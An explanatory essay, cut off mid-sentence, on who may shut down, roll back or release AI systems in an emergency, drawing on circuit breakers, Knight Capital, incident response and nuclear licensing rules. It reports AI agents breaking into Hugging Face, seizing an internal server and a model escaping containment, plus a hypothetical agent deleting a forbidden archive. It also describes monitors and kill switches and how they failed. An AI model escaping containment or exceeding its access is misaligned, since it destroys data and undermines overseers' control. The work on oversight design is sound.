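# Emergency authority over AI systems: who may shut down, roll back or release when there is no time to deliberate, and what to decide in advance

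## What must be decided, and how the available time is used up

Emergency authority over an AI system is the recognised right to stop the system, replace it with an earlier version, or give it new powers when there is no time for the usual approvals. For example, an engineer on duty at a software company might get an alert at two in the morning that an AI agent used to free up storage space is working in the customer archive, which it has no permission to enter. The agent may be deleting irreplaceable records, or it may be doing a job that a colleague gave it that afternoon without telling anyone, in which case stopping it would delay work that customers are waiting for. The engineer can act now on the little she knows or wait to find out more, but nobody has told her whether she may stop the agent, and her manager is asleep.

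### Models, agents and the parties who could act

The core of the agent is a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs, often one created automatically by learning from data. The program stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface for users or a filter for harmful content. An agent is an AI that plans towards a goal and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on the web or hand work to other agents. Minutes can matter because an agent takes the next step itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

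An emergency can start long before deployment, the point at which a system goes into operational use with real users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company runs its cybersecurity evaluations in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards off so that the results reflect the model's true abilities.

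Four parties could in principle step in. The developer trained the model and usually keeps the weights. A cloud provider may own the computers the model runs on. The customer (in the invented case, the software company) deployed the agent and set its permissions. A government may be able to order any of them to act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, sorts the possible measures by party. Organisations that use an AI system can disable the affected application or contain a compromised connection to it. AI providers can revoke access to the model, isolate the servers that run it, restrict what an agent can do, or return to an earlier version known to be safe. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market (The Next Web, 2026).

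### Shutdown, rollback and release

A stop is any halt to an AI system's activity, however small. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. A shutdown takes a whole model or service out of operation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that was in committee in September, contains similarly graduated measures, starting with limits on users' access and on computing power, followed by disabling one capability, suspension and finally shutdown.

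Operators can usually restart a service they have stopped, so a false stop, one ordered when there was no real danger, wastes time and loses work but doesn't end the service. It can still do serious harm. If a hospital depends on the service, a later restart doesn't help a patient who needed it during the outage. The bill's text mentions the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

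A rollback replaces the running version of a system with an earlier one. It is the natural remedy when an update has gone wrong, and it keeps the service going, provided that somebody saved the earlier version and has reason to trust it. It restores the model but does not undo what the model has already done, such as sending emails or deleting files, and the deleted files are lost unless there is a copy elsewhere. In the archive case, a rollback would give the company a better-behaved agent but would not bring back its records.

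Release here means giving an AI system users, tools, network access or powers that it did not have before, including by publishing its weights. A company under attack, for example, might urgently want to deploy a defensive agent on its own network with rights that nobody would normally grant. Most such grants can be revoked, but revoking them does not undo what the system has already done.

Published weights are the exception. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can roll back all existing copies once the weights are available for download. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but determined people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Fixes are also harder to distribute. The host of a closed model, which people can use only through the host's servers, can send a fix to every user at once,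 while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install it.

An action or harm is irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or so difficult that nobody would do it in the time that matters. Waiting is also a choice, and it can allow irreversible harm, so doubt should weigh differently in different decisions. Someone unsure about publishing a model's weights usually loses little by waiting a day, because they can still publish tomorrow, but someone unsure about stopping an agent may lose an archive by waiting fifteen minutes.

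### Where twenty minutes go

Nuclear safety engineers have a method for working out whether there is time to act at all, and it carries over well. The NRC, the US regulator of nuclear power, sets it out in NUREG-1921, a guide to judging how plant operators would respond to a fire. The guide starts from a time window, which runs from the start of the event until the action no longer helps, typically because irreversible damage has occurred. The rest is subtraction:

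time available = time window − delay before the operators acknowledge the warning

time required = time to think + time to carry out the action

The action is feasible only if the time available exceeds the time required. Otherwise, analysts are to assume the operators will fail, however well trained they are.

The available time for an AI system can usefully be divided into five stages: detection, recognition, decision, execution, and confirmation that the action worked. Detection lasts from the first wrong act until a responder looks at the warning. Recognition means finding out whether the warning is real and what it concerns. The NRC guide also calls for confirmation, for which operators may need instruments to verify that an action had the expected result and that the equipment will stay in the desired state. Confirmation is at least as necessary with software agents, since the same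 task may be running in more than one place.

We can also put invented numbers on the archive case. The archive holds several copies of every record, and the agent deletes one set of copies after another. The company can recover every record until the agent finishes deleting the last set, 20 minutes after it began, and none after that.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes used | Minutes left for the decision |
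|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software flags the deletions and the engineer opens the alert | 6 | 14 |
| Recognition | She checks the logs and finds that the deletions are real and that nobody ordered them | 5 | 9 |
| Execution | She withdraws the agent's access and ends its running tasks | 3 | 6 |
| Confirmation | She watches the archive to make sure that the deletions have ceased | 2 | 4 |

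The decision comes between recognition and execution, and the other stages leave only 4 of the 20 minutes for it. She could extend that to 6 by skipping confirmation, but she would then be relying on the stop to work the first time. If she wants time for a second attempt in case the first fails, she has to reserve 3 of the 4 minutes for it, which leaves 1 minute to decide.

If she has to call her manager, who has to call the head of operations, and this takes 15 minutes, the stop takes effect at minute 29. This is a late stop, meaning one ordered after avoidable harm has occurred. Suppose instead that the company has given her decision authority, the recognised right to order the stop without asking anyone else first. If she then needs 1 minute instead of 15, the agent halts at minute 15 and she has confirmation at minute 17. The NRC guide calculates a margin by dividing the spare time by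 the time required. By its formula, which leaves out confirmation, she has 14 minutes available and needs 9, a margin of about 56 percent. With the phone calls she needs 23 minutes, which is more than the 14 available, so the action is not feasible.

Fourteen minutes is a large gain, and all of it comes from the decision stage. If the monitoring software had taken 18 minutes to flag the deletions, she would have finished checking the logs at minute 23, and the archive would have been lost no matter who had the authority to act. Even an excellent rule about who decides shortens only one of the five stages. Better monitoring shortens detection, clear logs and practice shorten recognition, and a tested stop mechanism shortens execution.

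Such estimates also tend to be too optimistic. In an example from the NRC guide, the quickest response to a task takes 15 to 20 minutes, but 65 crews have all finished within 35, and the guide tells analysts to use 35. For an AI company, that would mean planning for how long a response takes when the engineer is asleep. The guide also warns about false signals. Checking them takes time, and at worst an operator trusts one and shuts down a working pump.

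OpenAI's published goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders around the clock. Responders may end the experiment immediately. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever set it off. This is a pre-committed protocol, a rule fixed before an emergency that determines who does what once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. It favours stopping, which is sensible when the activity is a test that staff can run again. But if notification and review each take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after detection, three times the whole window in the archive case. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations when nobody answers the page. That would be a default action, one that takes effect if nobody decides before the deadline.

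### Authority, means and information

The engineer in the example was able to do what she had the authority to do. Often, though, the authority to order a stop, the technical ability to carry it out and the knowledge that it is needed belong to different people. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given way of stopping a system, who need not be the system's developer or owner. If the agent runs on a cloud provider's machines and only the provider can end its tasks, the engineer's order works only if the provider's night staff are willing to act on it.

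How hard it is to get the means to shut down an AI system depends mostly on how far the system has spread. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that cutting a system off locally is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), but he called doing so globally almost impossible.

Missing information is a less obvious cause of delay. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone ordering a stop must determine: where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive measure that will end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify the result. These questions belong to the recognition stage, and a person with full authority can spend all the available time on them, even though someone else in the organization may already know the answers. OpenAI found that before the Hugging Face break-in,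 the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the significance of its agents' communication with one another.

Authority, information and means can all fail at once. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US officials could halt an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully. Officials' legal authority is uncertain, and they would first have to find the hardware. Cutting grid power also may not stop the system, since in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The researchers also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism seems fair given the table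 above, but who decides still matters, because in the archive case the time spent on phone calls was enough on its own to lose the records.

### The answers on offer

One answer is to replace the decision with a fixed rule. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. A similar rule would have stopped the archive agent at about minute 9, because no one would have had to recognize the problem or decide what to do. It would also have stopped the agent if the deletions had been legitimate.

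Another option is to let the person on duty decide with an incident commander, the one person who directs the response while the incident lasts. This keeps a human check on the alert but takes a few minutes, and it gives a heavy responsibility to someone who may be junior and tired.

Governments are the third candidate. An emergency power is a legal power that lets a government bypass ordinary procedure, but only in an emergency. Such a power is useful against a company that would rather keep its system running. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch even where building one is easy. But officials will usually hear of an incident later than the company does, which makes the early stages longer.

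Another option is to require several people to agree. This is slow and poorly suited to a 20-minute window, but it suits restarts and releases, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

Sceptics doubt that any of these arrangements deserves much trust. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches though it is unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is a mistake to picture a single switch, because it would have to cover so many interconnected technologies. On this view, a protocol written in advance may shut off the wrong thing, or may reassure people about a danger it cannot stop.

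## Let a fixed rule decide: the stock-market model

The simplest way to save time on a decision is to make it beforehand. Someone picks a quantity that a machine can measure and sets a limit for it. When the quantity crosses the limit, the system halts, regardless of who is on duty or what they think of the evidence. US stock exchanges have had such rules since 1988, and regulators have documented in detail how they performed.

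### How a market-wide halt works

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. A year later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US markets, approved the first circuit breakers. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current version permanent, the original rule closed the markets for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 250 points below its previous close. A fall of 400 points closed them for two hours. In 1988 those were falls of about 12 and 19 percent. Share prices then rose but the limits did not change, so by July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent. The exchanges switched to percentage limits in 1998. In a crash in May 2010, the market dropped 9 percent and rebounded without reaching the lowest limit, which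 was 10 percent at the time. The exchanges lowered the limits in 2012.

The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its closing value the day before. Suppose it closed at 5,000. If it falls 7 percent, to 4,650, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent, to 4,350, stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither happens from 3:25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent, to 4,000, ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

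The 15 minutes are a minimum, and no rule sets a deadline for a share to resume trading. When they are over, the exchanges hold a reopening auction for each share, in which they collect buy and sell orders and look for the single price at which the most shares can be traded. Futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, now resume five minutes before shares do, so that traders have some idea of the right price when the auctions begin.

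People still have work to do when a fixed rule triggers the halt. In March 2020, when a halt looked likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the limit was reached, and kept it open until every share was trading again. The exchanges also rehearse. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, describes industry-wide tests four times a year. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), a law firm's memo, lists discretionary powers to stop trading alongside the automatic halts. The rule guarantees a stop at 7 percent, and people with those powers can still order one sooner.

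The market did not reach the 2012 limits for almost eight years. Then, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, it fell past the 7 percent limit four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
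| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening bell, before most of the index's shares had begun trading. Mechanically, the system worked very well. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly each time, and all were trading again within 30 minutes of the end of the halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts over the four days, and the exchanges cancelled them, which the operator of an AI agent can seldom do with the agent's actions.

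It is less clear whether the halts calmed trading. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did. So did the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the businesses that run the circuit breakers, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no earlier trading for comparison, and prices usually settle as the morning goes on anyway. The SEC did find that the halts caused no apparent harm. Halting without harm is easier in a stock market than in most places, because the market closes every evening and everyone who depends on it has planned for that.

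### Limits closer to the fault

To handle sharp price moves in one company's shares, US exchanges use price bands instead of a market-wide halt. The plan, called Limit Up-Limit Down, took effect from 2013. The exchanges' systems set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, normally 5 percent either way for the largest companies and 10 percent for most others. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

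The bands move with the price, so a share can lose a fifth of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The market-wide rule ignores speed and measures only how far the market has fallen from the previous day's close. Anyone designing a trigger for an AI system faces the same choice between limiting the rate and limiting the total. A limit on deletions per minute would miss slow, steady deletion, while a limit per day would let rapid deletion do most of its damage before the trigger took effect.

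Both rules are triggered by prices, which move only after faulty orders have reached the market. The SEC's Market Access Rule (15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, applies before that point. It covers brokers, the firms through which everyone else's orders reach an exchange. A broker must have controls to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as duplicate orders and orders of an implausible price or size. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Each broker, not the SEC, chooses limits to suit its business, and it must connect them to a system that stops the orders.

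### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched the old function on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing the function afterwards.

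At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, naming the disused function. It sent 97 such emails before the market opened. Knight had never meant these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth, with its counter gone, kept buying and selling for customers after their orders were full. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected leftover shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy.

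For the next 45 minutes Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback made matters worse because the earlier version no longer worked, and the old function now ran on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, at about 10:15, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

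That is about $10 million a minute. The account where the shares were accumulating had a $2 million limit, and if the positions grew at an even pace, they passed it in about one second. But the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders. Knight was familiar with automatic shutdowns, since it had one for certain strategies of one trading group.

Human precautions could also have saved Knight. The SEC named several cheaper ones, including a second person to check the installation and a procedure for reading the emails, which had given staff an hour and a half's warning. It also faulted Knight for never telling its engineers when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such an instruction, an engineer who disconnected the system after five minutes would have kept the loss to roughly $50 million. An automatic block that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have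 kept it to a tiny fraction of that, without anyone needing to understand the fault.

The Market Access Rule was already in force, but it did not help either. Knight's staff had assessed the firm as compliant, mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that each one worked. They had not asked what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

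### The argument for rules

The obvious argument for a fixed rule is speed, and Knight is good evidence for it. When harm accumulates by the second, any procedure that involves a person will be too slow, however able the person is. But many emergencies leave several minutes to act, and in those cases the argument needs another premise, that people who have time to decide will be tempted to take too much of it.

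A hypothetical example shows how this can happen to a sensible person. An engineer gets an alert about a training run and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. A false stop would waste $300,000 of work. If the danger is real, each minute of delay does $1 million of harm. Stopping at once therefore has an expected cost of 0.9 × $300,000, or $270,000. Waiting one minute has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, so she should wait if she believes that one more minute will settle the question. A minute later the logs are still ambiguous, and the same calculation again favors waiting. After five minutes the expected cost of the delay has reached $500,000, nearly twice the expected cost of stopping at the start. Her arithmetic was right each time, but she was wrong to believe that the next minute would settle the question. A rule written in advance, based on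 records of how long such alerts take to resolve, would avoid that mistake.

The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to illustrate this kind of problem in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song but knows it will make him want to steer towards them and onto the rocks. So he has his crew tie him to the mast beforehand, with orders to ignore his pleas. Elster defines binding oneself as doing something now that makes it more likely one will carry out a later decision. The crew matter as much as the rope because, with wax in their ears, they can't hear the reasons for changing course.

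The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a related argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that doesn't assume anyone panics. One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there and the government builds no dams. But once houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people build because they foresee this. A government that is free to make the best choice at every moment therefore ends up with houses on the flood plain and pays for dams, while one that had banned building in advance would have neither.

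An AI company could get into the same position. If researchers expect managers to keep a valuable training run going through an alarm, they have little reason to design it so that it can stop and resume without losing much. When the alarm comes, stopping does cause a large loss, and the managers are right to hesitate. A rule that managers cannot waive gives researchers a reason to design for stopping, but only if the rule is credible. A US exchange needs the SEC's approval to change its circuit breaker, so it cannot drop the rule during a crash. Knight had set its $2 million limit for itself, and nothing forced it to comply.

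The remaining premise, predictability, comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. His *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Officials work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate the matter in advance, but less to apply, because drivers and judges can look it up. Rules are therefore worth the effort for situations that recur often in much the same form. When situations are rare and varied, it takes less work to wait and judge the case that arises.

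In markets, a known limit also lets thousands of firms stop together, so none loses business by stopping first. However, it may draw prices towards the limit as traders hurry to sell before the halt. Kaplow's reasoning only partly supports fixed rules for AI companies. Agents delete too much, spend too much or enter forbidden systems often enough to justify the work of writing a rule. But a rule written in advance is weakest in a new type of emergency, which is what people tend to worry about most.

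### What OpenAI has built

OpenAI has gone some way towards a fixed rule. On 26 August it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was building monitoring with tiered responses, "with the end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the meantime the most severe alerts went to people, under the 30-minute rule. A week later OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

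Part of this was evidently in use by 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Nobody had confirmed that the run had stopped when the alert was acknowledged. An automatic stop makes that check easier to forget, because whoever answers the alert may assume that the stop has already happened.

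By November OpenAI had a more robust mechanism. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese press report, a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly by sending the job's number to Control Room. The servers then reject the job's next request for output. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject every request until it is back, whereas Knight's orders went out unless somebody stopped them.

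A monitor can already operate the switch without a person. The switch covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to the remaining research jobs and trying to make the stop immediate. It does not cover the services that customers use, which have their own shutdown arrangements. In August, OpenAI still described fully autonomous shutdown for every severe issue as a goal. That goal requires both a fast switch and a reliable way to determine, without a person checking, that an issue is severe.

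### What could stand in for a price

The stock market has an unusually good measure in the S&P 500, a single number that an outside company calculates all day and no trader can easily fake. It sums up the judgement of many people with money at stake. A fall in the index is also close to being the harm the rule guards against. Even so, the MWCB Working Group wanted a second, independent calculation of the index in case the first failed.

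Nothing about an AI system has all these properties. The closest thing to a general measure of danger is the output of a monitor that looks for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. The first uses probes that read the model's internal activity, and the last before a person gets involved is an automated investigation. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The result is still one AI system's assessment of another, and the same company is responsible for both.

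It is still hard to tell how good that opinion is. OpenAI reported that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the behaviour involved, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in a different sort of incident.

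Simple counts are cruder but easier to trust. Software can tally the files an agent deletes, the money it spends or the computers it contacts. It can also compare what the agent does with what someone asked it to do, the check that Knight lacked. A disaster and a big legitimate job can produce the same count. But using a count doesn't require a theory of what the agent is trying to do, and the people who deploy the agent usually know what an ordinary day looks like.

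For that reason, the Market Access Rule seems a better model for AI than the 7 percent halt. It requires each firm to set limits for its own systems, connect them to an automatic block and check every year that the block still works, so no single number has to fit every firm. The software company with the archive could cap its storage agent at, say, 1,000 deletions an hour and forbid it to delete the last copy of anything. A colleague with a good reason to delete more would then have to ask for a higher limit in the afternoon, while the engineer's manager was available.

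## Let the person on duty decide: the incident-response model

A cap on deletions protects the archive only against deletion. If the storage agent started emailing customers' records to strangers instead, the deletion count would stay at zero, and a person would have to notice and decide what to do. Fire services and computer security teams have long handled such situations through incident response, which leaves much of the decision to whoever is on duty.

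### Why the person on the spot

The engineer reading the logs knows things that her manager doesn't. She can see how fast the agent is working, and she may remember that a colleague's forgotten job caused a similar alert last month. Explaining this by phone takes time, and the manager would then be deciding from a summary. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued more generally in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, that much of the knowledge needed for a good decision is specific to one time and place. Because this knowledge is hard to pass on to a central authority, he thought the people who have it should decide. *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. When something goes wrong, they let whoever knows most about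 the problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

People can also respond to events that nobody foresaw, which a fixed rule cannot do except by luck.

A third argument is that the power to stop is modest. An engineer who may only stop an agent can't publish a model's weights or give an agent new powers. If she stops the wrong thing, her manager can usually restart it in the morning. Some companies therefore give quite junior staff this power. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites Toyota, where any production worker may pull the andon cord to halt the line, and Amazon, where customer service staff may withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects.

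That third argument fails where stopping the system can hurt people, as it might if a hospital relied on it. An organisation can deal with this by deciding beforehand which kinds of stop the person on duty may order alone.

### Severity, command and containment

The Incident Command System grew out of the California wildfires of 1970, when fire services that had to work together used different terms and had no common chain of command. Under the system, the first qualified responder to arrive takes charge, however junior. Someone better qualified may take over later, but even a senior officer must first be briefed and complete an explicit handover, so that everybody knows who is in command.

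Software companies have copied much of this. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting staff, publishes its own procedure in which the incident commander outranks everyone else on the call, whatever their everyday jobs. The commander asks for facts, chooses between the options specialists offer, and gives each task to one person by name, but usually leaves the repairs to others.

The response starts with a severity level, which determines whom the software wakes and what they may do. The company with the archive might use three levels:

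| Level | Example | Whom the software pages | What the engineer may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An agent keeps failing at its task | Nobody until morning | Pause the task |
| 2 | An agent enters a system that it has no permission to use | The engineer on duty | Pause the agent and withdraw its access |
| 1 | An agent destroys data or sends it outside the company | The engineer and an incident commander | Stop all agents of that kind and disconnect the affected system |

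The first alert about the archive would be level 2. It would become level 1 once the engineer saw the deletions, but by then she could already have paused the agent, because level 2 allows it. The last column saves more time than the others because somebody has approved those steps in advance. If the engineer doesn't answer the page within a few minutes, the software calls the next person on the list.

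Responders then try to contain the harm before they look for its cause. Knight Capital's staff instead spent 45 minutes searching for a fault while their system kept trading. Containment can destroy evidence, but responders can limit the loss. When OpenAI's responders found on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken control of an internal server, they took it offline that day, preserved its storage for study and revoked the agents' credentials. O'Brien and colleagues mention that security teams also sometimes delay containment to learn who an intruder is and what it wants. That reason is weaker when the intruder is the company's own agent, since staff can usually read its logs afterwards.

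NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the best-known guidance on responding to computer security incidents. Its 2012 edition noted that containment decisions are much easier when an organisation has settled its strategy in advance. The current edition, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), treats incident response as part of everyday risk management. Three of its six functions (govern, identify and protect) are largely preparation, and the other three (detect, respond and recover) cover the incident itself. The current edition also recommends a written policy on roles and authority, including who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Containment may be automatic, chosen manually by responders, or handled by an outside firm on the organisation's behalf.

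NIST accepts that senior leaders may keep the decision on drastic measures, such as shutting down a critical service, rather than leave it to the person on duty. This fits the table above if smaller steps can contain the harm until a leader answers the phone. If they can't, reserving the shutdown for leaders causes the same delay that lost the archive, when phone calls took 15 minutes.

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues adapted the 2012 NIST guidance to advanced AI models, and their list of steps short of shutdown is still useful. A developer can block certain users or serve only an approved list. It can limit how many requests the model accepts per hour. It can also forbid particular uses or remove features, for instance by filtering dangerous outputs or preventing the model from setting its own sub-goals. Shutdown itself ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying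 it. A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company cuts hourly requests for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The paper also advises developers to write such measures into customer contracts and to prepare a fallback, such as an older model or human staff, for customers who can't do without the service.

The proposal's timing is out of date. In both of its hypothetical cases, the main decision waits for an emergency meeting. That delay was tolerable for misuse that built up over days, but it would be far too long for an agent that needs only 20 minutes to do damage. The proposal covers only models that are already available to customers and still under the developer's control, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal tests. It also doesn't specify who should have the authority, though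 it recommends automatic measures where people would be too slow and a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable.

### What a reactor operator may do

US nuclear law deals with a harder problem, where the people on duty need to do something the rules forbid. A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, detailed limits on how staff may run the plant. In the early 1980s the regulations still allowed no departure from them. NRC (1982) proposed to change this, explaining that operators were understandably reluctant to break their licences and that absolute compliance could prevent them from protecting the public.

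Its example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where staff needed to shut off tanks of emergency cooling water before the nitrogen pressurising them could get into the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant received its licence, and the specifications prohibited shutting off the tanks.

The exception, in force since 1983, is section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the federal regulations. As the eCFR, the government's online edition, sets it out, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if three conditions hold:

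- There is an emergency.
- The action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

The third condition suits people who are short of time, because they have to prove only that no lawful alternative is obvious at that moment, not that none exists.

NRC guidance on reporting describes a fairly undramatic case in which a technician was inside the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, while the plant ran at full power. One airlock failed, and the other's outer door was out of service until staff retested its new seals. Staff opened the inner door to let the technician out, which broke the containment's seal. The NRC counts plant workers among the people the exception protects.

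Under paragraph (y), a senior operator, who is licensed to direct the people at the controls, must approve the action before anyone takes it. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued for this rank in 1982, saying that ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the specifications. A review after Three Mile Island had recommended also requiring the agreement of the most senior plant and NRC staff available. The NRC refused to require its own staff's agreement, reasoning that this would in effect amend the licence and shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and that its people on site might not be qualified to judge.

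A senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may decide, however. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice to the industry, explains that the decision passes to more senior plant staff if they are available. They need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of anyone who does. The law therefore lets the person on duty act when superiors are absent, but once they arrive, rank counts for more than training. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the best-informed person should decide. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree, and the NRC allowed plants to keep that rule but did not require it.

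After a plant departs from its technical specifications, the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires it to tell the NRC as soon as practical and always within an hour. While the event lasts, the plant must report at once if conditions get worse, and must also report how well its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. It must keep a line of communication open if the NRC asks, and it files a written report later.

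The arrangement has lasted. The newer rules for reactors, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, repeat the emergency authority almost word for word.

An AI company could copy most of this. Suppose a contract guarantees a customer uninterrupted service and the customer's agent starts attacking other companies. The company could let a senior engineer on duty break the contract if the danger is immediate and no step the contract allows would obviously work, as long as she tells a named executive within the hour. This exception would be a standard, in Kaplow's sense, because nobody can list the cases in advance. The NRC admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on recognising such cases. But it could rely on the judgement of people who had passed its examinations, whereas no comparable licence exists for engineers who oversee AI agents.

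### OpenAI's 30 minutes

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, published in August 2026, covers the most severe alerts about its research models, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects a pause unless the safety, security and research teams can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive. The planned automatic termination would follow if nobody answered the page "within a short period of time", which OpenAI did not define.

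An ordinary practice would be to stop an experiment once someone has shown that it is dangerous. The two approaches agree whenever the facts are clear:

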